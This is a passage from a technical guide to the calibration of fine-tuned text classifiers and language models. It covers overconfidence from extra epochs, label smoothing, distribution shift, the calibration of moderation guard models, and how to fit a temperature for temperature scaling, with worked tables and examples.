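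Mistakes on training texts limit how much the model's confidence grows. If a model classifies 80% of these texts correctly and has no way to distinguish them from the rest, its loss is lowest when its confidence is 80%. Early in training, the model has seen each text at most a few times, so its accuracy on training texts is close to its accuracy on new ones, and fitting the training set also calibrates the model on new texts. After several epochs (passes through the training set), it may classify nearly every training text correctly, and the loss then no longer limits its confidence.

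Suppose a two-class classifier labels every training text correctly but only 90% of new texts, and is equally confident in every prediction. The table shows what happens as its logits grow.

| Confidence | NLL on training texts | NLL on new texts | ECE on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.441 | 20 points |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.470 | 9 points |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.692 | 9.9 points |

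Training improves calibration down to the second row and harms it afterwards. Accuracy on new texts stays at 90% throughout, so a team that tracks only accuracy won't notice the harm. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers this pattern as the reason base language models, which have trained only on general text, tend to be calibrated while many classifiers are not. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training past that point.

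At high confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) in the table can't exceed the error rate, which is 10 points. A very accurate classifier can therefore have a tiny ECE and still be almost certain of its few mistakes. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in computer logs, tested small neural networks that were more than 99.9% accurate. Their ECE was extremely small at every size, but a measure of their confidence on errors rose from 0.90 to nearly 0.99 as the networks grew.

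In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT, to recognize whether two questions mean the same thing. Its average confidence rose during training and was highest on Wikipedia passages, where it reached nearly 100% after three epochs. The task makes no sense for those passages. Before fine-tuning, the model was fairly well calibrated at its original task of guessing hidden words, with an ECE of 3 to 8 points on seven collections of text.

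### When fine-tuning reduced overconfidence

The Qwen3 experiments of Yaldiz and colleagues seem to contradict this. They fine-tuned models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples, either commonsense multiple-choice questions or messages from OpenAI's moderation dataset. They used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA to teach the models to give the right label immediately, and trained for five epochs, or about 80 weight updates. The table gives accuracy and ECE on further examples from the same dataset, both in percentage points.

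| Task | Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | None | 67.5 / 29.9 | 77.0 / 21.0 | 80.5 / 16.8 |
| Questions | Supervised | 68.6 / 7.4 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 |
| Questions | Reinforcement | 73.7 / 24.4 | 81.8 / 17.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| Moderation | None | 82.2 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 24.3 | 81.8 / 17.3 |
| Moderation | Supervised | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 |
| Moderation | Reinforcement | 87.8 / 12.2 | 89.0 / 11.0 | 88.8 / 10.7 |

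Both methods lowered the ECE everywhere, but for different reasons. When a classifier is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For the 8B model on moderation, this gives an average confidence of 99.1% before training, 99.5% after reinforcement learning and 92.0% after supervised training. Reinforcement learning cut the ECE from 17.33 to 10.68 because the model made fewer mistakes, although its confidence did not fall. Supervised training cut the ECE to 3.91 by improving accuracy and lowering confidence.

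In the reinforcement learning runs, the model attempted each example 32 times, writing out its reasoning separately each time. Training then made the attempts that ended in the right label more likely. The reward didn't depend on the label's probability, so a correct label with a probability of 60% received the same reward as one with 99%.

In principle, training could still have favoured reasoning that led a model to give its label a suitably lower probability. To see whether the models produced such reasoning, Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 answers per example from each model before fine-tuning. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the labels had a probability above 0.99, whether or not they were right, so training had almost no calibrated answers to reinforce.

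Their explanation is that the label merely repeats a conclusion already present in the reasoning. To test this, they replaced a model's reasoning about one example with its reasoning about another example that had received a different label. A harmless message might now come with an argument that some other message was a threat. The models switched to the label the new reasoning supported in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to one. The label's probability thus measures how clearly the reasoning points to it. A model whose reasoning concludes "unsafe" in six attempts out of ten could give that label a probability of 99% in each of the six.

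This convincingly explains why the final probability is uninformative, but it makes the comparison in the table less direct. The supervised models answered without reasoning, so part of the overconfidence may come from the reasoning rather than the reinforcement learning. Yaldiz and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning would make even a calibrated model overconfident, since it keeps raising the probability of correct labels, but they haven't tested this. They also picked the best checkpoint of each run on the test set, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they are.

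A proposed partial fix adds a separate loss for the label. This loss pushes the label's probability towards one if the label is right, and pushes the probabilities towards an even split among the options if it is wrong. The change lowered the 8B model's ECE on moderation from 10.7 to 7.1 and reduced accuracy by 0.3 points. Supervised training still gave a lower ECE on moderation at all three model sizes.

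### When fine-tuning increased it

Most studies of supervised fine-tuning report that large language models are more overconfident after fine-tuning. Many of these studies examine instruction tuning, which trains a base model on requests paired with good responses. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that calibration got worse in every language tested, including languages that probably weren't in the tuning data. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models, whatever the prompt format.

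Tan, Yang and colleagues (*BaseCal*, 2026) took the answers that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave to trivia questions and computed their probabilities under both the tuned model and the base model. The ECE was 17.3 points with the tuned model's probabilities and 3.1 with the base model's. The answers were identical, so accuracy can't account for the difference.

Much of the conflict with Yaldiz and colleagues comes from how well calibrated the models were before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can do little to improve the calibration of a base model that is already well calibrated and can make it much worse, whereas Qwen3 started with a confidence of about 99%. Instruction tuning also covers many kinds of request, while these studies measure calibration on trivia or exam questions, so the tuned model never learns how accurate it is on the task being tested.

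One result does not fit this explanation. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) took four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, already trained on human preferences, and fine-tuned them on 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions. They tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same collection. One of their methods was calibration-aware fine-tuning, an earlier technique for restoring lost calibration, and it left all four models with an ECE of about 24 points. Vicuna-7B's ECE had been only 5.8 points on a similar test before any of this training.

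### Epochs, data and learning rate

The number of weight updates might explain the gap between these two experiments. Both trained for five epochs, but Jin and colleagues had four times as many examples and updated the weights after every 16 instead of every 32, which makes 625 updates against about 80. The subject matter probably contributes too. A model can memorize the answers to 2,000 exam questions without learning much that helps it answer others, so its accuracy may be much higher on the training questions than on new ones.

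More updates don't always make calibration worse. In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa classifiers for ten epochs on either a full training set or a tenth of it. The full set meant ten times as many updates, yet it gave a lower ECE on all three of their datasets. With about 700 film-review sentences, accuracy was 91.2% and ECE was 7.4 points. With about 7,000, accuracy was 94.4% and ECE was 4.1 points. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an estimated average confidence of about 98.5% in both cases, so the extra data helped by making the classifier right more often. On news posts in 20 categories, confidence by the same estimate rose from 88% to 96%, but accuracy rose even more.

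Overconfidence probably depends on whether training raises confidence faster than accuracy on new texts. Small datasets are risky because a model can fit them completely and still misclassify many new texts.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (April 2026) tested the effects of epochs and data more systematically, though on translation, question answering and arithmetic problems instead of classification. It covered six models, three datasets and twelve ways of computing a confidence score, for 216 combinations. It measured the prediction-rejection ratio, which compares the ranking of outputs by confidence with a perfect ranking by quality. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one 0. Fine-tuning lowered the ratio in 112 combinations and raised it in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the 112 and 47 of the 104, so fine-tuning often changed the ranking, but not in a consistent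 direction.

The study also tracked the models over ten epochs. The ratio fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next, and the most reliable confidence score after one epoch was not always the most reliable after ten. Varying the training set from 100 to 2,000 examples made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations. This dropped to 13 when the number of updates was the same for every set size, which suggests that part of the apparent effect of training set size comes from longer training.

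The average log-probability of an output's tokens, the score closest to a classifier's confidence, tended to rise. Between consecutive epochs it increased for 51% to 68% of outputs, depending on the model and task. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about short passages, the score rose for 53% of answers, and fewer than a sixth of those answers had improved. Some of the rest were already right, so not every rise without improvement is overconfidence. Like other ranking scores, the prediction-rejection ratio would not detect a general rise in confidence that left the order of the outputs unchanged.

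The effect of the learning rate is less clear. Larger steps should raise the logits in fewer updates, so a high learning rate should act much like extra epochs. But Yaldiz and colleagues used a single rate for supervised training, and Kim and colleagues used the same initial rate for all their classifiers, so neither experiment tests this.

The evidence is mixed on whether LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, protects calibration. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning of RoBERTa on sentence pairs, using one random seed. Full fine-tuning gave an average confidence of 96% and an ECE of 1.8 points. LoRA gave lower confidence, 76% to 80%, but an ECE of about 15 points, and its calibration was worst on examples where human annotators disagreed. In the log study, raising the LoRA rank from 4 to 32 improved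 the F1 score from 0.61 to 0.94 but left the ECE almost unchanged. LoRA models can also be overconfident, as described in a later section on ensemble members that need fewer computing resources.

### Stopping early and softening the labels

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score. For good probabilities, that score should be the NLL, which in the first table is lowest at a confidence of 0.90. Accuracy is the same in every row, so it would not help to choose between them. Early stopping needs no extra training, but He et al. report that it could not fix RoBERTa's near-certainty about irrelevant passages, and the 112 deteriorations in the April study occurred even though the fine-tuning runs used early stopping.

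Label smoothing changes the target of training. Instead of a probability of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, the model aims for

$$y_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[k \text{ is the true class}] + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With three classes and β = 0.1, the targets are 0.933 for the true class and 0.033 for each of the others. The loss is now lowest when the true class's logit is 3.33 above the others, and a model that goes beyond this gets pushed back. The limit is the same whatever the model's accuracy, however. With these targets, a classifier that is right on 70% of new texts can still report 93%.

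In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) instruction-tuned three base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets each and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Label smoothing with β = 0.1 lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in all nine cases and changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. For Llama 3 8B on one dataset, the ECE fell from 5.0 to 1.2 points, and for Gemma 2 2B it fell from 34.1 to 2.0.

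Smoothing helped Llama 3 models with 3 billion parameters less, and those with 1 billion less still. Huang and colleagues argue that a model with short internal vectors and a very large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability on one token, so it has little overconfidence to remove. This limit should rarely affect a classification layer with three outputs.

The gains for ordinary text classifiers look much smaller. When Kim and colleagues used full training sets, label smoothing lowered the ECE from 2.4 to 2.1 points on question types and from 4.1 to 3.8 on film reviews, but raised it from 9.5 to 9.8 on news posts. Jin and colleagues also found that after label smoothing on exam questions, their models lost 14 to 16 points of average accuracy on five other language tests. This side effect would matter little for a model that only sorts tweets.

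### Changing the loss or staying close to the original model

Replacing the logarithmic loss had a larger effect in tests by Kim and colleagues, who trained on the Brier score and added a penalty for very concentrated predictions. As a classifier grows more confident in a correct label, the gradient of the Brier score shrinks much faster than that of the logarithmic loss. With two classes, as the true class's probability rises from 0.70 to 0.99, the gradient on its logit shrinks by a factor of 30 with the logarithmic loss and by more than 600 with the Brier score.

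With full training sets, this combination cut the NLL from 0.264 to 0.173 on film reviews and from 0.683 to 0.580 on news posts. An ensemble of normally trained models reached 0.192 and 0.623 and used several times as much compute for inference. With a tenth of the data, the ensemble had a lower NLL on news posts (0.790 against 0.861) and about the same NLL on film reviews. These results are from 2023 and cover small models, but they are a reason to compare ensembles with a well-trained single model as well as a standard one.

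He et al. tried to keep the fine-tuned model close to the original, on the theory that fine-tuning destroys features that had supported good calibration. One method penalizes the distance between the new and original weights. Another, Mixout, randomly resets some weights to their original values during training. Their own method trains the model to predict hidden words while it learns the classification task. The table shows the ECE of RoBERTa on test texts from the same source as its training texts, averaged over five runs.

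| Method | Sentence pairs | Question pairs | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| LoRA | 1.3 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Penalty for moving from original weights | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Mixout | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Practice at guessing hidden words | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Guessing hidden words gave the lowest ECE on the first two tasks and came close on the third, and its accuracy was never more than a point below that of full fine-tuning. LoRA lowered accuracy by two to four points and made the ECE on story endings much worse. The practical gain on familiar text is modest because the ordinary models were already within 2.5 points of perfect calibration there. All four alternatives to full fine-tuning lowered the ECE by more points on unfamiliar text than on familiar text.

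### Bilevel optimization

Jin and colleagues proposed a more elaborate remedy in August 2026. Bilevel optimization nests one training problem inside another. The inner problem is ordinary fine-tuning, except that the loss multiplies each token's logit by its own factor and adds its own constant. The outer problem adjusts these factors and constants to spread out the model's predictions on held-out texts, as measured by their entropy:

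$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Maximizing entropy alone would produce a useless model that always gives every class the same probability, so the method requires the weights to remain good at the inner task. Solving this exactly would take far too much computation for a large model, so Jin and colleagues run a few ordinary training steps from the current weights and treat the size of the drop in loss as a sign of how far the weights are from the inner optimum.

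On exam questions from the same collection as the training data, the method gave ECEs of 17.5, 3.8, 8.6 and 25.3 points for the four models. Using entropy as a penalty without the nesting gave ECEs between 21 and 27 points. The nesting therefore helps, a great deal for two of the models. But the entropy objective does not identify the point at which confidence matches accuracy. The outer objective does not require labels, but Jin and colleagues chose the method's settings by looking for the lowest ECE, and computing ECE does require them.

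Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on 1,000 labelled questions after training, did better than the bilevel method on all four models, with ECEs of 2.2, 2.9, 5.9 and 5.6 points. The bilevel method did better on three of the four models when the training data came from elsewhere. On this evidence, temperature scaling, the simpler method, is the better choice for a classifier that has labelled validation texts from the same source as the texts it will classify.

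## How calibration holds up across datasets

Suppose a team fine-tunes a moderation classifier on posts from a gaming forum and later wants to use it on a parenting forum. Researchers call the difference between the training texts and the texts to be classified distribution shift. A calibration method may improve the probabilities on both forums if the team trains a classifier and fits the method separately on each. But that doesn't show that the gaming classifier will be calibrated on parenting posts, or that a temperature fitted on gaming posts will suit them.

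Pineda Arango and colleagues fine-tuned separate models for each of their six datasets, so their results don't measure calibration under shift. The same is true of *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026), which adds a small second model to a large one. Across six datasets and three calibration methods, the pair always had a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) than the large model alone, and a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in 17 of 18 comparisons. But the best weight for the small model varied, and with one method it fell to almost zero on two datasets, so weights fitted on one dataset could easily be wrong for another.

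### Comparing NLL between datasets

To judge NLLs such as the fifty-model ensemble's 0.48 on tweets (three classes) and 0.035 on encyclopedia entries (14 classes), it helps to compare them with a baseline that ignores the text and gives each class its frequency in the data, $\pi_k$. The NLL of this baseline is

$$H = -\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k$$

If the classes are equally common, the baseline's loss is 1.10 for three classes and 2.64 for 14. The ensemble's loss would then be 56% lower than the baseline's on tweets and 99% lower on encyclopedia entries.

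The baseline NLL, which comes from always predicting the class frequencies, is lower when one class is rare. If 5% of posts break the rules, the baseline is 0.199, so a classifier with an NLL of 0.25 does worse than predicting 5% for every post. If half the posts break the rules, the baseline is 0.693, and an NLL of 0.25 is 64% below it.

The baseline doesn't correct for label noise, however. If one label in ten is wrong at random in a balanced two-class dataset, even a perfect classifier has an NLL of 0.325, only 53% below the baseline's. The comparison is therefore better for checking whether probabilities are useful at all than for ranking results from different datasets.

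Some fine-tuned models fail this check. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, tested the language model Flan-T5 on seven datasets with little training data. On film reviews in five grades, fine-tuning it with worked examples in the prompt raised its score from 38 to 47 out of 100, compared with prompting alone, but the NLL went from 1.23 to 2.34. Giving each grade a probability of one fifth would have scored 1.61. On a dataset of customer requests, the same training lowered the NLL from 0.21 to 0.08, so even with fresh training, a method can help on one dataset and do harm on another. (The paper's ECE values are unusable. One is 0.94 for a very confident two-class model that was right 95% of the time.)

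### What changes from one source to another

If a new source uses different vocabulary, the classifier has to rely on the few cues it recognizes, and nothing in its training lowers its confidence when most words are unfamiliar. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) gave guard models a prompt a few words at a time. The models' confidence often jumped to near-certainty as soon as a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, whatever the rest of the prompt contained. One of the models, WildGuard, correctly allowed only 77% of a set of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

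Class frequencies can change even if the texts in each class look the same. Suppose half the posts in the training source break the rules. The classifier gives a 90% probability of a violation to nine tenths of the violating posts and one tenth of the allowed ones, and 10% to the rest. On the new forum, only 5% of posts break the rules.

| | Training source | New forum |
|---|---|---|
| Violating and allowed posts | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 19,000 |
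| Posts with a 90% probability | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| Share of these that break the rules | 90% | 32% |
| Posts with a 10% probability | 1,000 | 17,200 |
| Share of these that break the rules | 10% | 0.6% |

Two out of three flags are now wrong. The usual ECE stays at 0, because the classifier is still 90% confident in every verdict and right 90% of the time. An ECE computed from the probability of a violation rises from 0 to 0.16.

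*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the standard correction, which shifts the log-odds of every prediction by the same amount. Violations made up 50% of the texts in the training source but only 5% on the new forum, so the odds of a violation fell from 1 to 1/19, and the team divides all predicted odds by 19. A predicted probability of 90% means odds of 9, which become 9/19, or a probability of 32%. The team only needs to know the new class frequency, but the correction fails if the texts within each class have changed too.

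With two classes, temperature scaling can't move a probability from one side of 50% to the other, because it only divides the logits by a positive number. Platt scaling can, because it also fits an offset. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), one confidence measure from Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 63 points on texts rated for emotional intensity. With 1,000 labelled examples, temperature scaling reduced this to 18 points and Platt scaling to 5.

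Finally, labelling rules may differ. If the parenting forum bans diet advice and the gaming forum allows it, a post giving diet advice has a different correct label on each. The team can't detect this from the posts alone, so it needs labels made under the new rules. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested ShieldGemma, a guard model whose policy covers only four types of harm, on six moderation benchmarks with broader or different definitions. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful texts.

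How a benchmark handles unclear cases also matters. For one benchmark, Hu labeled statements harmful if raters scored their toxicity 4 or 5 and harmless if they scored it 1 or 2, and excluded those scored 3. A live forum contains many statements that would score 3, and a classifier is likely to make more mistakes on them than the benchmark suggests.

### Early tests with BERT and RoBERTa

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on one dataset for each of three tasks, then tested them on a second dataset for the same task. For inference, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the second dataset covered new genres. For paraphrase, they were trained on pairs of Quora questions and tested on pairs of tweets. For continuation, they chose the most plausible of four endings to a passage, and the second dataset had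 wrong endings designed to fool such models. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy and ECE in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

| | Inference | Paraphrase | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training source | 91.2 | 91.1 | 82.5 |
| Accuracy, new source | 78.8 | 86.7 | 41.7 |
| ECE, training source | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| ECE, new source | 3.6 | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| ECE, new source, with the training source's temperature | 1.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |
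| Best temperature, training source | 1.16 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| Best temperature, new source | 1.25 | 2.79 | 2.77 |

The temperature from the training source worked well for inference, where the two sources needed nearly the same value, but helped little on the other tasks. BERT showed the same pattern. On continuations, RoBERTa's accuracy halved, but its average confidence (estimated as accuracy plus ECE) also fell, from about 84% to 54%, which limited the rise in calibration error.

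Label smoothing cut RoBERTa's ECE on the new continuations from 11.9 to 2.1 points but raised it from 1.8 to 8.8 on the original ones. That makes sense if smoothing lowers confidence everywhere, which helps where the model is overconfident and hurts where it is already well calibrated.

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, found much worse calibration even without any distribution shift. They fine-tuned BERT on six topic-classification datasets of newsgroup posts, scientific articles and Yahoo questions, with 8 to 134 classes. The ECE on new texts from the same sources was 6.7 to 11.6 points. On 15 newsgroup categories, a small neural network without pretraining had an ECE of 4.0 points, against 9.5 for BERT, although BERT was more accurate. Desai and Durrett, by contrast, found that pretrained models were usually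 better calibrated than older ones. Training set size probably explains much of this conflict. Kong and colleagues had 7,000 to 23,000 texts per dataset and trained for up to ten epochs, while Desai and Durrett's inference dataset contains more than half a million sentence pairs.

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE in all six cases, to between 3.6 and 8.2 points. Kong and colleagues' own method reduced it to between 3.0 and 4.4 points. Their method trains the model on blends of similar texts with blended labels, and penalizes confidence on artificial inputs unlike any real text.

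They also tested BERT on newsgroup categories that were missing from its training data, where the ideal confidence is one in fifteen. They treated every text below a confidence threshold as unfamiliar and averaged the F1 score for detecting the new categories over thresholds up to 50%. BERT scored 2.7 out of 100, and their method only 9.7. When the model had trained on all 20 categories and the unfamiliar texts were film reviews, BERT scored 21.7 and their method 63.9. A new topic on a familiar forum may therefore be harder to detect than an entirely different kind of text.

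### A larger model under shift

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and tested it on three other sets. They also trained separate models on two of those sets, so we can separate the effect of a new source from the effect of harder questions. The table again uses percentage points.

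| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after training on the same set | ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| SciQ | 92.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8 | 18.3 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1 | 25.4 | not given | 21.8 |

ECE is nearly three times as high on ARC-Challenge as on ARC-Easy. Most of the increase comes from harder questions rather than distribution shift, since a model trained on ARC-Challenge itself did almost as badly. The model stays just as confident on the harder questions. Accuracy plus ECE, which approximates an overconfident model's average confidence, is between 97% and 99% in every row, whereas RoBERTa's confidence had dropped by about 30 points on difficult continuations.

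We therefore can't safely assume that a current model will have the very low ECE that Desai and Durrett measured on familiar text. Label smoothing no longer has a clear advantage under shift. It lowered Llama's ECE on two of the three new datasets and slightly raised it on the third. It now helped on the original questions, where Llama was already overconfident.

Xie and colleagues' own method did better. It saves an early checkpoint, chosen on validation data, and penalizes later training for moving away from that checkpoint's probabilities. It also uses how close each text's internal vector is to the average for each class. The ECE fell to 9.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 12.5 on CommonsenseQA, though accuracy on ARC-Challenge also fell by about two points. The methods they compared it with don't include temperature scaling, so it isn't clear how much of this gain that simpler correction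 would have achieved.

### Moderation classifiers

The guard models that Liu and colleagues tested show how much one classifier's ECE can vary. The table gives the ECE of two of these models on four sets of user prompts.

| Prompts | Share unsafe | Llama-Guard ECE | WildGuard ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 11.0 | 19.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 9.0 | 33.8 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 32.6 | 4.4 |
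| HarmBench | 100% | 68.1 | 6.3 |

The two models have opposite strengths, as one would expect if Llama-Guard tends to answer "safe" and WildGuard "unsafe", since each would look best calibrated where that answer is often correct. An average over such datasets depends heavily on their mix of classes. But class frequencies can't explain everything. On jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a chatbot's safeguards, the six guards that could classify prompts had ECEs of 35 to 69 points.

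Hu removed the effect of class frequencies by taking about 200 texts, half of them harmful, from each of seven benchmarks, but calibration still differed widely between benchmarks. OLMo 2 7B, a general-purpose model without moderation training, had an ECE of 3.9 points on one benchmark and 44.6 on another. With only 200 texts per benchmark, chance can add a few points to an ECE when the true calibration error is small, but it can't explain a 40-point difference. Four fine-tuned guards were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, with an average ECE of 13 points against 20.5 on benchmarks with no known overlap with the guards' training data.

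Newer guard models are also miscalibrated. Lek and colleagues measured an average ECE of 13.8 points for Qwen3Guard and 8.8 for their own model, LLaDA-Guard, on benchmarks outside LLaDA-Guard's training data. LLaDA-Guard hides some words of a prompt and measures how well it can predict them, first assuming the prompt is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It uses the difference in log-probability as the logit. Training thus uses all the words, not just a final label, which may make the model less dependent on single alarming phrases.

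Calibration is even worse on more complex inputs. *UniGuard* (2026) reports ECEs of 40 to 49 points for the smallest Qwen3Guard on three benchmarks that go beyond ordinary prompts and replies. The model's F1 score was below 0.10 on two of them, so recalibration alone would not have made it useful there.

Ranking seems to hold up better than calibration when the dataset changes. Qwen3Guard still ranked unsafe texts slightly better than LLaDA-Guard on average. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict was right and tested them on 13 held-out datasets. Their AUROC was high throughout, but the best ECE was 20.6 points, which is far too high to rely on a fixed confidence threshold.

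### Adapting a correction to the place of use

Liu and colleagues also compared two temperatures for classifying WildGuardMix. They fitted one on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which many safe prompts resemble unsafe ones, and the other on 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix itself. On prompts, the XSTest temperature lowered the ECE of three Llama-Guard models by 0.1 to 2.6 points, and the WildGuardMix temperature lowered it by 4.1 to 8.7 points. On chatbots' replies, the XSTest temperature worsened the calibration of two of the three models. Desai and Durrett's finding that a temperature transfers well only when the new source needs a similar one thus holds for these larger models. Even the WildGuardMix temperature left ECEs of 16 to 20 points on prompts, so rescaling alone was not enough to calibrate the models.

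*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to fit the temperature without labels, by matching a tuned model's confidence to that of its base model on texts where the two agree. In one test, this lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 21.8 to 3.9 points. The method depends on the base model being calibrated for the task, which is doubtful when the task is to apply one forum's own rules.

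*BUDDY*, a method from 2026, combines a large dataset with a small sample from the place of use. It has three steps:

1. It fits an ensemble of calibrators on the large dataset.
2. It fits a separate temperature for each of several groups of examples, because some groups may be more overconfident than others.
3. It adjusts the result to the place of use by giving more weight to examples that resemble the small sample. A discriminator, which is a model trained to tell the two datasets apart, supplies the weights.

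Such weighting usually divides the discriminator's probability that an example comes from the small sample by the probability that it doesn't. An example at 80% gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and one at 20% gets 0.25. The gaming forum's posts about children would then count for more than its posts about weapons. This works only if the two sources overlap. If almost nothing on the gaming forum resembles a parenting post, a handful of examples get nearly all the weight and the fit becomes unstable. The method also requires the task to be the same in both sources, so it can't correct for different labelling rules.

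*BUDDY* improved calibration on multiple-choice and open-ended question answering, which are rather different from moderation. Its abstract describes results with "few target samples" but gives no minimum number. The nearest guide for moderation is the work of Liu and colleagues, where 100 labelled examples were enough for a clear improvement but would not be enough to confirm good calibration. When accuracy is 80%, an estimate of it from 100 texts has a standard error of four percentage points, and reducing that to one point would take about 1,600 labelled texts.

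## Correcting a classifier with one temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax step:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. At *T* = 2, the logits of the coffee tweet shrink from 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 to 1.0, 0.25 and −0.5, and the confidence in "negative" falls from 79% to 59%.

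Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made temperature scaling the standard correction for neural networks. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a 1958 paper by D. R. Cox, who used it to test whether two-class probabilities were calibrated.

### Fitting the temperature

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the finished classifier on the validation texts and store the logits and the true labels.
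2. Compute the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the stored predictions at many temperatures, and keep the temperature with the lowest NLL.
3. Divide the logits of every new text by that temperature.

Finding the temperature doesn't change the model's weights or require running the model again. Guo and colleagues' search took about ten iterations, a fraction of a second. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tried 60 temperatures between 0.05 and 5, then searched more finely around the best one. Such simple methods work because the NLL is a convex function of 1/*T*, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum.

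Take the ten forum posts from earlier, all classified with 95% confidence and eight of them correctly. A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so the difference between the two logits is ln 19, or 2.944. A confidence of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 and a difference of ln 4, or 1.386. The temperature that turns one into the other is

$$T = \frac{\ln 19}{\ln 4} = \frac{2.944}{1.386} \approx 2.12$$

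This is also the temperature that the search would find, because the NLL of these posts is lowest at a confidence of 0.80.

Mattei and Loureiro show that, in general, the best temperature makes a classifier's average loss equal the loss expected if its own probabilities were true. At 95% confidence, the expected loss is 0.199, but the ten posts have an average loss of 0.640. At 80% confidence, both are 0.500.

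Temperature scaling doesn't need the original logits. Raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the same answer as dividing the logits by *T*. For example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 become 0.976 and 0.244, which rescale to 0.80 and 0.20. Researchers can therefore correct stored probabilities, as long as the software that saved them didn't round small values to zero.

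### What one temperature leaves unchanged

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. With two classes, the ranking of texts by confidence doesn't change either, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and a gap of 3 remains larger than a gap of 2 at any temperature. A team that sends its 500 least certain posts to reviewers each day would therefore send the same 500 after the correction.

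With three or more classes, the temperature can change how examples rank by confidence. Suppose a classifier gives the three classes probabilities of 69%, 31% and almost 0% for one tweet, and 79%, 10.5% and 10.5% for another. The second tweet has the higher confidence before scaling, but at *T* = 2 its confidence is 58%, below the first tweet's 60%.

One temperature also moves all confidences in the same direction. Suppose a two-class classifier gives half its posts 95% confidence and the other half 70%, and is right on 80% of each half. The first half needs a temperature above 1 and the second needs one below 1. The NLL is lowest at *T* = 1.69, which lowers the confidence to 85% on the first half and 62% on the second. This brings the first half closer to its 80% accuracy but moves the second further away, so the expected calibration error (ECE) falls only from 12.5 to 11.4 points.

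### Corrections with more parameters

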